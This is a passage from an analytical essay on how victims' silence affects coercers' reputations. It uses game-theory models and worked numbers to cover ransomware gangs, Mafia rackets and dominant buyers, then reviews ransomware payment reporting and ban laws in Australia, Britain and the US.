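Whether silence helps a coercer depends on what the victim would otherwise have said. A shopkeeper who keeps quiet about paying a gang hides the fact that it threatens people, which the gang may be happy for everyone to know. Silence helps the gang much more when the shopkeeper refused to pay and came to no harm. Silence can therefore affect a coercer's reputation for predation quite differently from its reputations for resolve and reliability.

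### When a bad name makes coercion unprofitable

The earlier condition for when a reputation for predation makes coercion unprofitable used *s*, the chance that the victim makes the coercion public. But counterparts may also hear of a concession through leaked files, an arrest or a talkative insider. A fuller version replaces *s* with *q*, the chance that a concession becomes known by any route. Coercion then loses on average when

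*q* × *n* × *L* > *g*

where, as before, *n* is the number of other counterparts, *L* the loss when one of them withdraws, and *g* the gain from the concession. With *g* = 10, *n* = 50 and *L* = 1, *q* must exceed 0.2. If victims' silence keeps *q* down to 0.1, the coercer loses an average of 5 in business for every 10 it extorts, and coercion pays.

A silent victim still knows about the coercion, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a threat can end profitable trade between victim and coercer. If the victim also withdraws business worth 1, whether or not anyone else learns of the coercion, *q* has to exceed only 0.18.

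The condition covers only one concession at a time, so it overstates how well reputation deters coercion. A coercer that extorts six counterparts before any news gets out gains 60, and loses only 50 even if all 50 others then leave. Exposure that would deter a single act of coercion may therefore not deter a rapid series of them.

*Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations* (Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser, 2010) models a similar effect in ordinary cheating. One party decides whether to trust a second, who is then tempted to betray it. The gain from betrayal varies from deal to deal. Future partners see only how many black marks the tempted party has, and some betrayals leave no mark. The tempted party betrays its partner whenever the gain exceeds the expected loss from another mark. The chance that a betrayal will go unrecorded reduces that expected loss, so it weakens the deterrent.

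Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm earns 1 from each fair deal and has a 90% chance of surviving to make the next one. The extra gain from betrayal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and nobody deals with the firm after its first black mark. If every betrayal leaves a mark, the firm betrays its partner only when the extra gain is above about 9.3, which happens in 7% of deals. If only one betrayal in ten leaves a mark, the firm betrays its partner when the extra gain is above about 3.1, which happens in 69% of deals. Partners in this model lose as much from a betrayal as they gain from fair treatment, so at the 69% rate they would do better not to deal with the firm.

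Aperjis and colleagues also find that parties with more black marks are less likely to betray anyone, because they are closer to the point at which nobody will trust them. A single exposure could therefore restrain a coercer even if the parties it deals with do not leave immediately. This result assumes that all parties have the same character. If some are more ruthless than others, a black mark is also evidence that its holder is one of the more ruthless ones.

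Victims' silence also hurts honest firms, because it makes a clean record less reassuring. Suppose one firm in five is a coercer, and each coercer has extorted five partners. If each victim has a one in two chance of speaking, a firm with no complaints against it has less than a 1% chance of being a coercer. If each victim's chance of speaking is only one in ten, that rises to 13%, not much below the 20% a newcomer would assume without checking any records.

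### Counterparts who cannot leave

The condition also assumes that counterparts can avoid the coercer. A ransomware gang's victims do no business with it that they could withdraw, so *L* is zero and coercion is profitable no matter how many of them speak out.

Many coercers have some counterparts who can leave and others who can't. If only 10 of the 50 can leave, the coercer loses 10 when exposure is certain, which cancels its gain. The other 40 may also fear the coercer more once they hear what happened. If each of them gives up an extra 0.25, the coercer gains another 10 and ends up ahead, so it has no reason to want its victim to keep quiet.

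Researcher Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* distinguishes extortion from "brinkmanship", his term for threatening to wreck a deal that would benefit both sides, for instance in trade talks. A negotiator known for carrying out such threats receives fewer and worse offers. But people who face extortion have to deal with the extortionist, so a fearsome reputation brings in money.

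Readers of the essay tested this distinction on a dominant buyer such as Walmart. In one example, checking a new supplier costs Walmart $1 and no supplier will sell for less than $10. One supplier offers a price of $10.50. Walmart refuses and publicises the refusal, even though a replacement will cost it at least $11, so it gives up at least 50 cents to frighten other suppliers into offering $10. Suppliers with other large customers could respond by staying away, but a small supplier that depends on Walmart can't. One reader objected that turning down a supplier is not extortion if an adequate replacement is available, which again raises the problem of defining the default.

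People who cannot stop dealing with a coercer may still be able to punish her together. *Factors of extortion scenarios* changes its example so that Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. She can threaten the ten one at a time with impunity if they do not coordinate, but if they coordinate perfectly, she has less to gain from each of them and faces retaliation from all ten. They can coordinate only if they know about the threats against one another, so a victim who pays and says nothing leaves the next one to face Alice alone.

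### What observers learn from an untested threat

When a victim concedes, the coercer doesn't have to show whether it would have carried out its threat. The standard analysis of how people judge resolve in such cases comes from two papers about monopolists.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models a monopolist facing a series of possible rivals. Each rival decides whether to enter the market, and if one enters, the monopolist either fights it, at a loss to both, or gives way. A coercer is in much the same position, since each victim decides whether to refuse, and after a refusal the coercer either carries out the threat, at some loss, or drops it.

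If everyone knows that carrying out a threat hurts the coercer more than it helps, the coercer will drop its threat against the last victim, because there are no later victims to intimidate. It therefore gains nothing by punishing the second-to-last victim either, and the same reasoning works back to the first, so no victim should give in. The economist Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because people expect a chain store that fights early rivals to scare off later ones. Kreps and Wilson resolve the paradox by adding a small chance that the coercer enjoys punishing victims. An ordinary coercer can then gain by imitating one that does.

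Suppose a coercer threatens 20 victims in turn, and everyone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that it is the kind that always carries out its threats. A victim who refuses gains as much if the coercer backs down as they lose if it punishes them. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, the first 17 victims concede. Their fear is justified, because even a coercer that is not of this kind would punish any of the first 16 who refused, to protect its later income, and would probably punish the seventeenth for refusing.

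After 17 concessions, observers still put the chance that the coercer is the ruthless kind at 10%. The eighteenth victim refuses, because with so few victims left an ordinary coercer would back down two times out of three. Observers learn more from the coercer's response to this refusal than from all the earlier concessions. If it carries out its threat, the chance that it is ruthless rises to 25%. If it backs down, the chance falls to zero and the last two victims refuse as well.

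In the same example, even a 0.1% initial suspicion that the coercer enjoys fighting, instead of 10%, is enough to make victims concede as long as at least ten victims are left.

Kreps and Wilson assume that every victim sees everything that happened to earlier ones. If victims hide their concessions, observers lose little information about the coercer's resolve, because they would have learned little from the concessions. In practice, a concession can be informative if the victim knew more than the observers did. For example, if a company hires an experienced negotiator and still pays, others have some reason to think the threat was serious.

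The coercer benefits much more from the silence of a victim who refused and was not harmed. In the model, backing down once in front of other victims permanently destroys the coercer's reputation. If the victim who refused is the only witness and says nothing, the coercer can make the same threat to the next victim with its reputation intact.

A companion paper, Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), reaches similar conclusions. By "predation" they mean cutting prices to hurt a rival, so they are studying a reputation for resolve. Fighting always leaves their monopolist worse off in the short run, but rivals suspect that it might follow a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing the market. They find that when these suspicions are very slight, the prospect of a fight keeps rivals out and the monopolist almost never has to fight.

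A very successful coercer may leave little sign of violence. An outsider who sees no burnt shops in a street cannot tell whether the shopkeepers pay nothing or all pay on time. Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping companies used in price wars against newcomers, which any other company considering the trade could observe. Victims of extortion seldom see so clearly what happened to other victims.

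### A public record made up of carried-out threats

Outsiders usually see the threats a coercer carries out more easily than the ones it doesn't, so the coercer looks more determined than it is.

| What happened | Number of threats | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| The victim conceded | 70 | Nothing |
| The victim refused and the coercer carried out the threat | 10 | The harm |
| The victim refused and the coercer dropped the threat | 20 | Nothing |

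The coercer carried out only 10 of the 30 threats that victims defied. Outsiders know about only those 10, so every threat they know of was carried out.

This difference can decide whether the next victim pays. If the demand is £10,000 and the threatened harm would cost £25,000, a victim who trusts the public record expects to lose £25,000 by refusing, and so pays. Knowing the true rate at which threats are carried out, the same victim would expect to lose only about £8,300 and would refuse. Refusing would look cheaper than paying only if more than 15 of the 20 victims for whom the threat came to nothing spoke up.

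A sensible victim will suspect that some dropped threats never became public, but it can't know how many. The true rate of one in three may also understate how often the coercer would have carried out its threats against the 70 victims that conceded, because victims are more likely to refuse if they think the coercer is bluffing.

Ransomware gangs can make the distortion worse, since they choose which refusals to publicise and sometimes add false listings.

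### Why a coercer may welcome one public refusal

Armstrong argues that the number of other people a coercer hopes to frighten matters more than the current victim. An extortionist with twenty targets may want one to refuse, because punishing that one in public can get full payment from the other nineteen instead of partial payments from all twenty.

A victim that is punished and hides the damage deprives the coercer of an example that could persuade other targets to pay in full. Suppose a coercer demands 10 from each of twenty targets, who doubt the threat and pay only 6 each, for a total of 120. If one target instead refuses to pay anything, the coercer spends 15 on punishing it, and the other nineteen all hear about it and pay in full, the coercer ends up with 175. If those who don't hear about the punishment still pay 6, at least six of the nineteen must hear about it for the coercer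 to end up with more than 120. Ransomware gangs can use leak sites to advertise the punishment without the victim's help.

A reputation for never giving in protects a victim less in this situation. If the two were alone, the coercer would gain nothing by punishing someone who will never pay, but with nineteen others watching, it may punish that person anyway to influence the others.

Armstrong sets out how this changes with the number of coercers and victims.

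| Coercers | Victims | Armstrong's example | What he expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | The United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War | No single best strategy, and much depends on the people in charge |
| One | Many | A mafia selling "protection", or Rome demanding tribute | Extortion works well and is hard to resist |
| Many | One | A government that terrorist groups threaten | The victim has good reason to refuse, and coercers have little reason to carry out their threats |
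| Many | Many | None given | Hard to predict, with several possible stable patterns |

When one victim faces many coercers, the victim's reputation matters most, because each concession may encourage the other coercers. Armstrong thinks refusing to negotiate with terrorists has served governments fairly well, although the kidnapping figures discussed earlier give this only weak support. But terrorist groups usually have several governments to choose from, so a group that kills a hostage from one country may be trying to impress another country's government.

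Ransomware involves many coercers and many victims. Kreps and Wilson analyse a smaller case in which two opponents meet repeatedly and neither knows how tough the other is. Each has a reputation to protect, so both may keep fighting at a loss in the hope that the other will give in first. A player who isn't actually tough eventually gives in, but both can lose a lot before then. A gang and a large insurer that negotiate over one client after another could end up in a similar contest.

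A coercer can also demonstrate its resolve in private. One example, from the discussion of Armstrong's essay, is a blackmailer who releases one photo while holding others the victim would not want published. A gang that publishes stolen files in stages does something similar. The victim then knows the threat is real, whether or not anyone else hears about it.

### Why ransomware gangs need past payers

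A gang that has locked a company's files can sell the company a key only if the company expects to receive one that works. That expectation depends on what earlier payers say about their experience, so their silence can cost the gang money.

*Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) models a gang that attacks a new victim in each period. The victim decides whether to pay, and the gang then decides whether to return the files. Returning them takes effort, mainly to guide victims through the decryption. If the gang's past conduct has no effect on what victims believe, the gang avoids this effort by never returning files, and victims who understand this never pay.

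If one broken promise would end all future payments, even an impatient gang returns the files. In one example, helping a victim costs the gang 1% of the most that any victim's files are worth. The gang then keeps its promises as long as it values income in the next period at more than about 2% of the same income now.

Cartwright and Cartwright then let victims judge the gang by how it treated the last several people who paid. If victims look only at the most recent payer, a gang that cares enough about future income always returns the files. If they look at a very large number, one broken promise hardly affects the average, so the gang profits from cheating occasionally.

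The model also covers the case where most payers stay silent. Suppose a gang usually collects £100,000, returning the files costs it £2,000, and it values each payment at 0.95 of the one before. Victims judge it by the last 20 payers they can hear about. If every payer speaks, one broken promise lowers the next 20 ransoms by £5,000 each, which costs the gang about £61,000 in present value. If only one payer in ten speaks, cheating costs it £9,500 on average, still more than the £2,000 it would save. Cheating becomes profitable only when the share who speak falls to about one in fifty. So if victims can tell whether they got what they paid for, a few payers who speak are enough to keep a gang fairly honest.

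A gang can build its own reputation only if victims can tell it from other gangs. Cartwright and Cartwright point out that if victims lump all ransomware together, a gang that returns files improves its competitors' reputation as much as its own, so it has little reason to return them. They cite CryptoLocker and CryptoWall as having a good reputation for returning files and WannaCry as having a bad one. Survey evidence available to them in 2019 suggested that victims who paid got their data back about half the time. At those odds, a company that valued its files at £100,000 and knew nothing more about the gang would pay up to £50,000.

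Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware Negotiation*, separate trust in a gang's promises from belief in its threats. Suppose victims fully believe that the gang will destroy their files but have no reliable way to judge whether it keeps promises. Even after being paid, the gang would find it cheaper to delete the files than to restore them, so a rational victim refuses to pay and the gang deletes the files. With a working reputation system, the gang would gain trust by keeping its word and lose trust by breaking it. If that gain and loss together are worth more to the gang than the cost of restoring the files, it restores them after payment. A victim then pays if it can afford the ransom and values its files at more than the price.

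A ransomware gang therefore needs more than a reputation for resolve. If no victim who paid ever told anyone what happened, the gang would have trouble selling its decryption keys, however much victims feared it.

But a gang's reputation can spread without payers speaking publicly. Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021) report in *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* that professional negotiators know from experience how reliable each kind of ransomware is and how aggressively its operators bargain. A company can hide its payment from the press and still add to the negotiator's knowledge. The next client then learns privately that the gang's key is likely to work. This suits the gang, because news of its reliability reaches the people deciding whether to pay and no one else.

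Negotiators also pass on the gang's reputation for resolve. Ryan and colleagues assume a gang may walk away from a low counteroffer, giving up a ransom so that later victims bargain less hard. In their formula, a moderately aggressive gang has a 50% chance of abandoning talks if the victim offers half the demand, and a gang twice as aggressive has a 75% chance. Walking away makes sense for the gang only if later victims or their negotiators hear about it.

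Some ransomware gangs fail to return files even when they mean to, because mistakes during encryption can leave the data unrecoverable. The victim usually finds this out after paying. A gang can make its keys more reliable by investing in better software, but it has little reason to do so if future victims will not hear that its keys work. In Ryan and colleagues' model, a gang must invest 2% of the value of the victim's files for its key to work half the time, 8% for it to work 80% of the time, and 18% for 90%. The exact numbers follow from an assumed formula.

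Cartwright and Cartwright suggest that the authorities publicise gangs that fail to return files, so that victims stop paying them. A complete and accurate public record would also show which gangs do return files, which would help those gangs get paid. The authorities therefore have reason to publish selectively, though victims who notice may trust them less.

### What police found on LockBit's systems

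Victims can test a decryption key as soon as they get it, but they cannot check whether a gang they paid to delete stolen data has done so. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* finds that a good reputation is critical to gangs that rely on locking files. It also finds that gangs using what it calls "ransomware 2.0", where they can profit from the stolen data, may do better by manipulating their reputation.

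Observers can be very wrong about a gang's reliability. As Coveware noted, many advisers considered LockBit fairly safe to pay until police seized its systems in February 2024 and found data that victims had paid it to delete.

Those advisers were judging LockBit by the only part of its promise they could observe. Suppose a gang promises 100 paying victims that it will delete their data, but keeps all of it and later misuses the files of three. Even if those three trace the misuse to the gang and complain publicly, observers will think it kept its promise to the other 97.

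More openness from payers would not have fixed this. Most could have said truthfully that nothing bad had happened so far, which would have made LockBit look more trustworthy. Only someone with access to the gang's files could have corrected it. The police also used LockBit's seized leak site to publish information about the gang, much as Cartwright and Cartwright had recommended for gangs that break their promises.

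The LockBit seizure gives victims of other gangs good reason to doubt promises of deletion, because those promises are just as hard to check. LockBit's conduct may therefore have damaged its competitors' reputations for reliability as well as its own. The seizure does not show that every gang keeps data after victims pay to have it deleted, or how often LockBit misused the data it kept.

### Impostors who borrow the coercer's name

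A frightening reputation is also useful to criminals who did nothing to earn it. In *Payment, Protection and Punishment*, Smith and Varese (2001) model business owners who pay the Mafia because they fear what it will do if they refuse. Their willingness to pay attracts fakers, who claim to be from the Mafia and demand money too. In the basic version of the model, real Mafiosi punish a refusal if there are few police, while fakers never do.

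An owner who pays every collector never finds out which ones were real Mafiosi. Suppose a collector demands £100, and a real Mafioso would do £1,000 of damage if the owner refused. The owner does better to pay as long as the chance of punishment is above 10%, so paying makes sense until nine in ten collectors are fakers.

Owners can expose fakers by sometimes refusing to pay. But some of the people they refuse are real Mafiosi, who punish the owners to restore the Mafia's reputation. Once owners are afraid again, the fakers return and the cycle repeats. Smith and Varese add that changes in policing, succession disputes within the Mafia and inflation can all set off new violence. They conclude that places with mafias are inherently turbulent, contrary to the popular belief that racketeers fully control their territory.

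Owners who keep their payments secret from each other make it easier for impostors to collect. If two owners talked about their payments, they might discover that different men had collected from them in the same gang's name. The secrecy also hurts the real Mafia, which cannot stop impostors it doesn't hear about. Ransomware gangs have a similar problem. Cartwright and Cartwright warn that a gang known for returning files may attract copycats that take the money and return nothing, which can damage the original gang's reputation if victims can't tell them apart.

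*The Extortion Relationship* (2016) uses a simulation based on Smith and Varese's model to examine how much a racket depends on victims learning from each other. In it, 1,000 business owners each pay 100 a month if they think the chance of punishment is high enough. In the first version, owners learn only from their own experience. They are certain of punishment just after suffering it, and the chance they perceive then falls by about 9% a day. Punishment would cause 1,000,000 in damage, so an owner keeps paying until the perceived chance drops below one in ten thousand, which takes 97 days.

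In the first version of the simulation, when each punishment cost as much as ten owners paid in a month and there were no fakers, the Mafia could not afford to punish anyone, and every owner resisted. In the second version, owners also noticed what happened to their neighbours, and the Mafia needed far fewer punishments to keep them paying. If victims could hide violence from their neighbours, the Mafia would have to use more of it or lose control. But a burnt shop is hard to hide, so other owners usually learn of the punishment even if the victim says nothing.

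### Which silences help the coercer

The effect of a victim's silence depends on whether it conceded, what the coercer did next, and whether other counterparts can avoid the coercer.

| What the silent victim knows | Effect if counterparts can leave | Effect if they cannot leave |
|---|---|---|
| It conceded and the coercer kept its promise | Usually helps the coercer, which keeps its other business | Hurts the coercer, because future victims do not learn that paying works |
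| It conceded and the coercer broke its promise | Helps the coercer | Helps the coercer |
| It refused and the coercer carried out the threat | May help or hurt, since the news would drive some counterparts away and frighten others | Hurts the coercer, unless it can publicise the harm itself |
| It refused and the coercer dropped the threat | Helps the coercer | Helps the coercer |

An ordinary company that bullies one of its many suppliers is usually in the middle column. If most of its other suppliers could sell elsewhere, the company does best when the bullied supplier tells nobody, and that supplier often has its own reasons to keep quiet. A ransomware gang is in the right-hand column. It does best if victims who paid tell their negotiators that the decryption key worked, the press reports on the companies whose data the gang published, and the companies it threatened and then left alone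 say nothing.

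## Do reporting laws bring concessions into the open?

Most ransomware victims that pay keep the payment from the public, so some governments are starting to require them to report it. Australia has required larger businesses to report ransom payments since May 2025, Britain plans a similar duty, and the United States is finishing one for critical infrastructure. These laws mostly produce confidential reports. The police may learn a lot from them, but others facing the same coercer learn nothing unless the authorities pass the information on. A separate American rule requires public disclosure, but only from publicly traded companies.

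All of these rules deal with attacks on computer systems, so they don't require a shopkeeper who pays a gang, or a supplier that gives in to a bullying supermarket, to tell anyone.

### What victims must report, and to whom

| Rule | Who must report | What, and how fast | Who sees the report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian payment reporting | Businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or more, and operators of critical infrastructure | Payments, within 72 hours | Government bodies, for limited purposes | In force since 30 May 2025 |
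| British plan | Medium and large organisations | Attacks, within 72 hours of discovery and again after 28 days; payments, within 24 hours | Government, police and intelligence agencies | Not yet law |
| US critical infrastructure rule | About 316,000 organisations under the draft | Substantial attacks, within 72 hours; payments, within 24 hours | Federal agencies | Awaiting final approval |
| US rule for listed companies | Companies with publicly traded shares | Attacks that matter to investors, within four business days of deciding that they do | Anyone | In force since December 2023 |

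Australia's duty to report begins only when a victim pays. The Department of Home Affairs' *Mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion payment reporting is active*, a factsheet on the law, lists what the business must report, including how the attackers got in, what they demanded and received, and how the two sides negotiated. Gifts and services count as payments too. The reports go to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. Because reports are due within 72 hours of payment, many will arrive too early to show whether the gang kept its word.

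The British plan covers attacks as well as payments. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) describes a written statement that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, made to Parliament on 3 December 2026. Jarvis (2025) had proposed a broader scheme in July 2025 that covered all ransomware incidents and gave victims official guidance before they decided how to respond. Victims would have had to tell officials that they intended to pay. Under the new plan, they have to report a payment only afterwards, according to CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure*.

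The change means officials can't stop a payment that would break sanctions law. But they may still hear of an attack in time to help, since the first report is due 72 hours after discovery and negotiations can last for weeks. In Australia, a victim can negotiate for a month and pay before the law requires it to report the payment.

The American reporting duty for critical infrastructure comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The duty has no effect until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 for review, which was still under way on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

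Much of the delay comes from disagreement about how many organisations should have to report. CISA's 2024 draft would cover about 316,000, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) reports that Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, called the draft "not good" and wanted one reporting rule in place of many. The final version may therefore be narrower.

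### Australia's 94 reported payments

Australian organisations reported 94 payments in the first eight months, according to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026). Businesses above the turnover threshold made 75, and critical infrastructure operators made the other 19. Most of the figures became public only because a security company, Secolve, obtained them through a freedom of information request. The department withheld the amounts of individual payments, which the law protects.

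At that rate, Australia would have about 141 reported payments a year. PwC's *Annual Threat Dynamics 2026* (2026) counted 124 Australian victims on leak sites in 2025, which allows a rough check on that figure. If gangs list four in five of the victims that refuse, about 155 Australian organisations refused, and 141 payers would mean that 48% of victims paid. If Australian victims instead pay at the usual rate of about a quarter, 141 payers would mean that about 420 refused and that gangs listed fewer than a third of them. So either Australian victims pay unusually often or leak sites miss most refusals.

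Surveys do not settle which it is. Tarre (2026), in *Many ANZ ransomware victims still pay, study finds*, reports that 34% of attacked organisations in a survey of Australia and New Zealand had paid. FBC News' *More Australian firms are panicking and paying ransoms* (2026) cites another survey that put the figure at 52% for Australian organisations. Commvault and Veeam, the companies behind the surveys, both sell data-recovery products.

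Australia's privacy regulator also appears not to hear about many ransomware attacks. Information Age's *Ransomware gangs target cybersecurity workers’ families* reports that the regulator received notices of 302 cyber incidents in the first half of 2026, of which 22%, or about 66, involved ransomware. Victims had been filing about 70 payment reports every six months. If only some victims pay, there should be far more attacks than payments, so many victims evidently did not notify the regulator. Some had no duty to, because the law requires a notice only when a data breach is likely to cause people serious harm.

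The 94 reports also undercount payments. According to Maruccia's *Australia becomes first country to force disclosure of ransomware payments*, the law applies only to the largest 6.5% of Australian businesses, which produce about half of the country's output. Some of these businesses have presumably paid without reporting it.

### What the police learn and counterparts do not

Confidential reports are most useful to investigators when they come from several victims of the same gang, because investigators can then compare payment addresses and methods of entry. Suppose a gang attacks four companies, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting. The chance that at least two report is 18%. If each company has an 80% chance of reporting, it rises to 97%. A law that makes most victims report could therefore help investigators more than in proportion to the increase in reports.

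The authorities can also warn others. CISA told Federal News Network that it would use incident reports to spot trends and quickly alert other potential victims. Australia's stated purposes include finding out which gangs are most active and advising businesses based on the trends. Such warnings can describe the gang and its methods without identifying the victim, so other companies get much of the benefit of the victim's account while the victim avoids most of the harm of speaking publicly.

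A report that stays in a government database does not raise *q*, the chance that counterparts learn of a concession. Ransomware gangs have little to fear from a higher *q* anyway, and these laws hurt them only by leading to arrests, better defences or fewer payments. An ordinary company that coerces its suppliers has more to fear from a higher *q*, but the reporting laws do not cover that kind of coercion.

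### Whether small fines can overcome silence

An Australian business that fails to report a ransom payment faces a fine of up to A$19,800. Although this is far less than the average ransom among S-RM's clients (US$296,000), it can still make reporting worthwhile, because the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught only has to exceed what the business expects to lose by reporting. If reporting in confidence costs a company A$5,000 in staff and legal time, and failing to report risks the full fine, the company does better to report as long as the chance of being caught is above about 25%. If the law instead required a public announcement that would cost the company A$200,000 in lost trade, the company would do better not to report, even if it were certain to be caught and fined.

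The Australian law reduces the legal risk of reporting. Courts generally cannot admit what a business writes in its report as evidence against it, and the business keeps its legal privilege, which addresses the lawyers' main worry about sharing findings. There are exceptions for false statements, breaches of the reporting law itself, coroners' inquests and royal commissions.

The first results suggest that fear of the fine was not the main reason businesses reported. Until the end of 2025, the department took what it called an education-first approach and planned to pursue only the worst cases, so most of the 94 reports arrived while the risk of a fine was very low. The reports may have come mainly from companies that routinely obey the law, in which case the businesses most determined to hide their payments are still hiding them.

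A duty to report cyber incidents does not guarantee that they are reported. Only 35% of Australian federal bodies told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) about at least half of the cyber incidents they noticed in 2024–25, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*. Many of the unreported incidents may have been too minor for the duty to apply, so the 35% figure may understate compliance.

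### Britain's plan to ban payments

Besides reporting, the British plan includes a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. According to Help Net Security, the ban also covers data-only extortion, and organisations that break it could be fined. The argument for the ban is that criminals will leave these organisations alone once they know an attack will earn them nothing. A hospital's promise never to pay is hard to believe when patients are at risk, but a law makes it more credible.

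In the government's consultation, 72% of respondents supported the ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. These are opinions from people who chose to respond.

Attackers may not know who is subject to the ban, because the government will tell infrastructure operators privately and, for security reasons, will not publish a full list. When Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who could not tell whether a victim was allowed to pay, a spokesperson did not respond. Suppose 10 of 100 possible targets are subject to the ban and never pay, while a quarter of the rest do. A gang that cannot tell them apart expects 22.5% of its targets to pay, down from 25% before the ban. The ban therefore makes all 100 slightly less attractive and gives the 10 no special protection.

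This objection is weaker for hospitals, schools and councils, because any gang can recognise them. Secrecy also helps private companies, because a company that is free to pay could claim to be on the list and the gang could not check.

Even a gang that knows who can't pay may attack anyway. Help Net Security reports that some participants in a workshop at the defence think tank RUSI doubted the ban would reduce attacks much, because most attackers are opportunistic and do not single out Britain. They also thought that British victims were probably fewer than one in ten worldwide, so gangs would hardly notice the lost income. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* (2026), James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT said that gangs would probably turn to organisations outside the ban, and that many public bodies already had policies against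 paying.

Exemptions could further weaken the ban's deterrent effect. Jarvis said in December 2025 that there would be "national security exemptions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say*. The exemptions would spare the government from having to let a vital service collapse, but they would also give gangs that know about them a reason to cause as much disruption as they can, in the hope that ministers will allow a payment.

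A ban could also make payments more secret, because an organisation that reported paying would be admitting that it broke the law. Uber's payment to its hackers shows how a manager can disguise a ransom as a routine expense when the truth would be damaging.

Italy's experience shows why it is hard to measure how much a ban on ransom payments reduces kidnapping. In 1991 it began freezing the assets of victims' families to stop them from paying. Kidnapping for ransom became rare over the following decade, but it had already been declining. Families that planned to pay in secret also had good reason not to report the kidnapping to the police, so the official figures would have fallen whether or not the law worked.

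In Britain the problem is probably smallest among public bodies, if many of them already refuse to pay. It could be worse among private infrastructure operators, which may lose a lot of money in a shutdown and have more ways to pay through someone else.

### Public filings and the MeridianLink complaint

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires publicly traded companies to announce any material cyberattack, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor. The company must describe the attack and its likely effect on the business, but the rule does not specifically require it to say whether it paid a ransom. In 2024 SEC staff explained that paying does not remove the duty to announce a material attack, even if the attack is already over. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that this duty will continue alongside CIRCIA.

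A public filing can still make a payment harder to hide, because silence about a ransom is more suspicious once the attack is public. If enough victims who refused to pay say so in their filings, a filing that doesn't mention a ransom will start to look like an admission of payment.

Gangs can also use a disclosure duty to threaten their victims. In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, listed MeridianLink, a Californian company that sells software to banks and credit unions, on its leak site. The gang claimed to have stolen the company's data without encrypting anything, and threatened to publish it within 24 hours. It also said it had reported MeridianLink to the SEC for failing to disclose the breach within four business days, and posted pictures of the complaint form and the SEC's automatic reply.

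The complaint had no legal basis. The SEC had adopted its rule in July, but companies did not have to comply until 18 December. Even after that date, the four days would have started when MeridianLink decided the attack was material, not when it happened. MeridianLink said it had contained the incident and found no evidence that anyone had got into the systems its customers used. No public enforcement action followed.

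Once ALPHV had complained openly, it could no longer charge MeridianLink for keeping quiet. It may have wanted to frighten later victims, much as a gang does when it publishes the files of a victim who refuses to pay. A gang that wanted money for its silence would make the threat in private, so outsiders would see few of the cases in which the threat worked.

A threat like ALPHV's works best against a company that is hiding something it should have disclosed. It has little force against one that has already reported, which gives companies another reason to report early. But such threats also complicate the case for heavier penalties. An Australian business that pays and fails to report gives the gang a second secret to use against it, and a larger fine makes that secret more valuable. Under the British ban, an organisation that paid illegally would give the gang proof that it had broken the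 law.

### Evidence that would show whether the laws work

To show that a reporting law reduces extortion, researchers would need to count attacks and payments the same way before and after it took effect, and compare the change with that in similar places without such a law. The official Australian figures do not allow this because they begin on the day the law came into force. They also cover payments but not refusals, so they cannot show what share of victims paid. A British MP who wants a similar law called Australia's scheme successful so far, according to Westminster Brief. The scheme has produced reports of 94 payments, but these do not show whether extortion has fallen.

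Leak-site counts go back further and show a smaller rise in Australia than elsewhere. The number of Australian victims in PwC's count rose by a third in 2025, from 93 to 124, while gangs' claims worldwide rose by half. IDM gives an increase of 59% for the Asia-Pacific region. A difference of this size could easily have causes other than the law, which was in force for only seven months of that year.

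Counting the victims named on leak sites could mislead people about whether a law works, because the sites mostly list victims that refuse to pay. Suppose gangs attack 400 companies a year and list four in five of those that refuse. If a law cut the share that pay from 50% to 25%, payments would halve, but listed victims would rise from 160 to 240.

The British plan could produce better evidence, since it requires the same organisations to report both attacks and payments. Officials could then calculate a payment rate, which they cannot do now. In April 2026 the junior minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that, because of under-reporting, there was "no single authoritative estimate" of that rate (Parallel Parliament, *Cybercrime and Cybersecurity*, 2026). Starting the reporting duty a year before the ban would also give officials a baseline for judging the ban. If both start together,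 nobody will be able to tell how many of the newly reported attacks would previously have gone unreported.

North Carolina and Florida have barred public bodies from paying ransoms since 2022, so researchers could compare attacks on councils and schools there with those in similar states that allow payment. Attacks that disrupt public services are hard to hide, so this comparison would be more reliable than one between private companies.

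Compliance with the reporting laws is easier to test. When police next seize a gang's records, Australian officials could check how many of the Australian payers listed there had reported paying, much as the FBI compared Hive's records with the reports it had received.

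## Can victims report safely, and can their reports be trusted?

A law can let victims report a coercer in confidence, but their identity may stay secret only until the authorities act. If a gang collects money from one restaurant and the police question its members the next day, the gang can guess who called them. Victims who expect this may stay silent even if reporting is free and easy.

### Threats against people who complain

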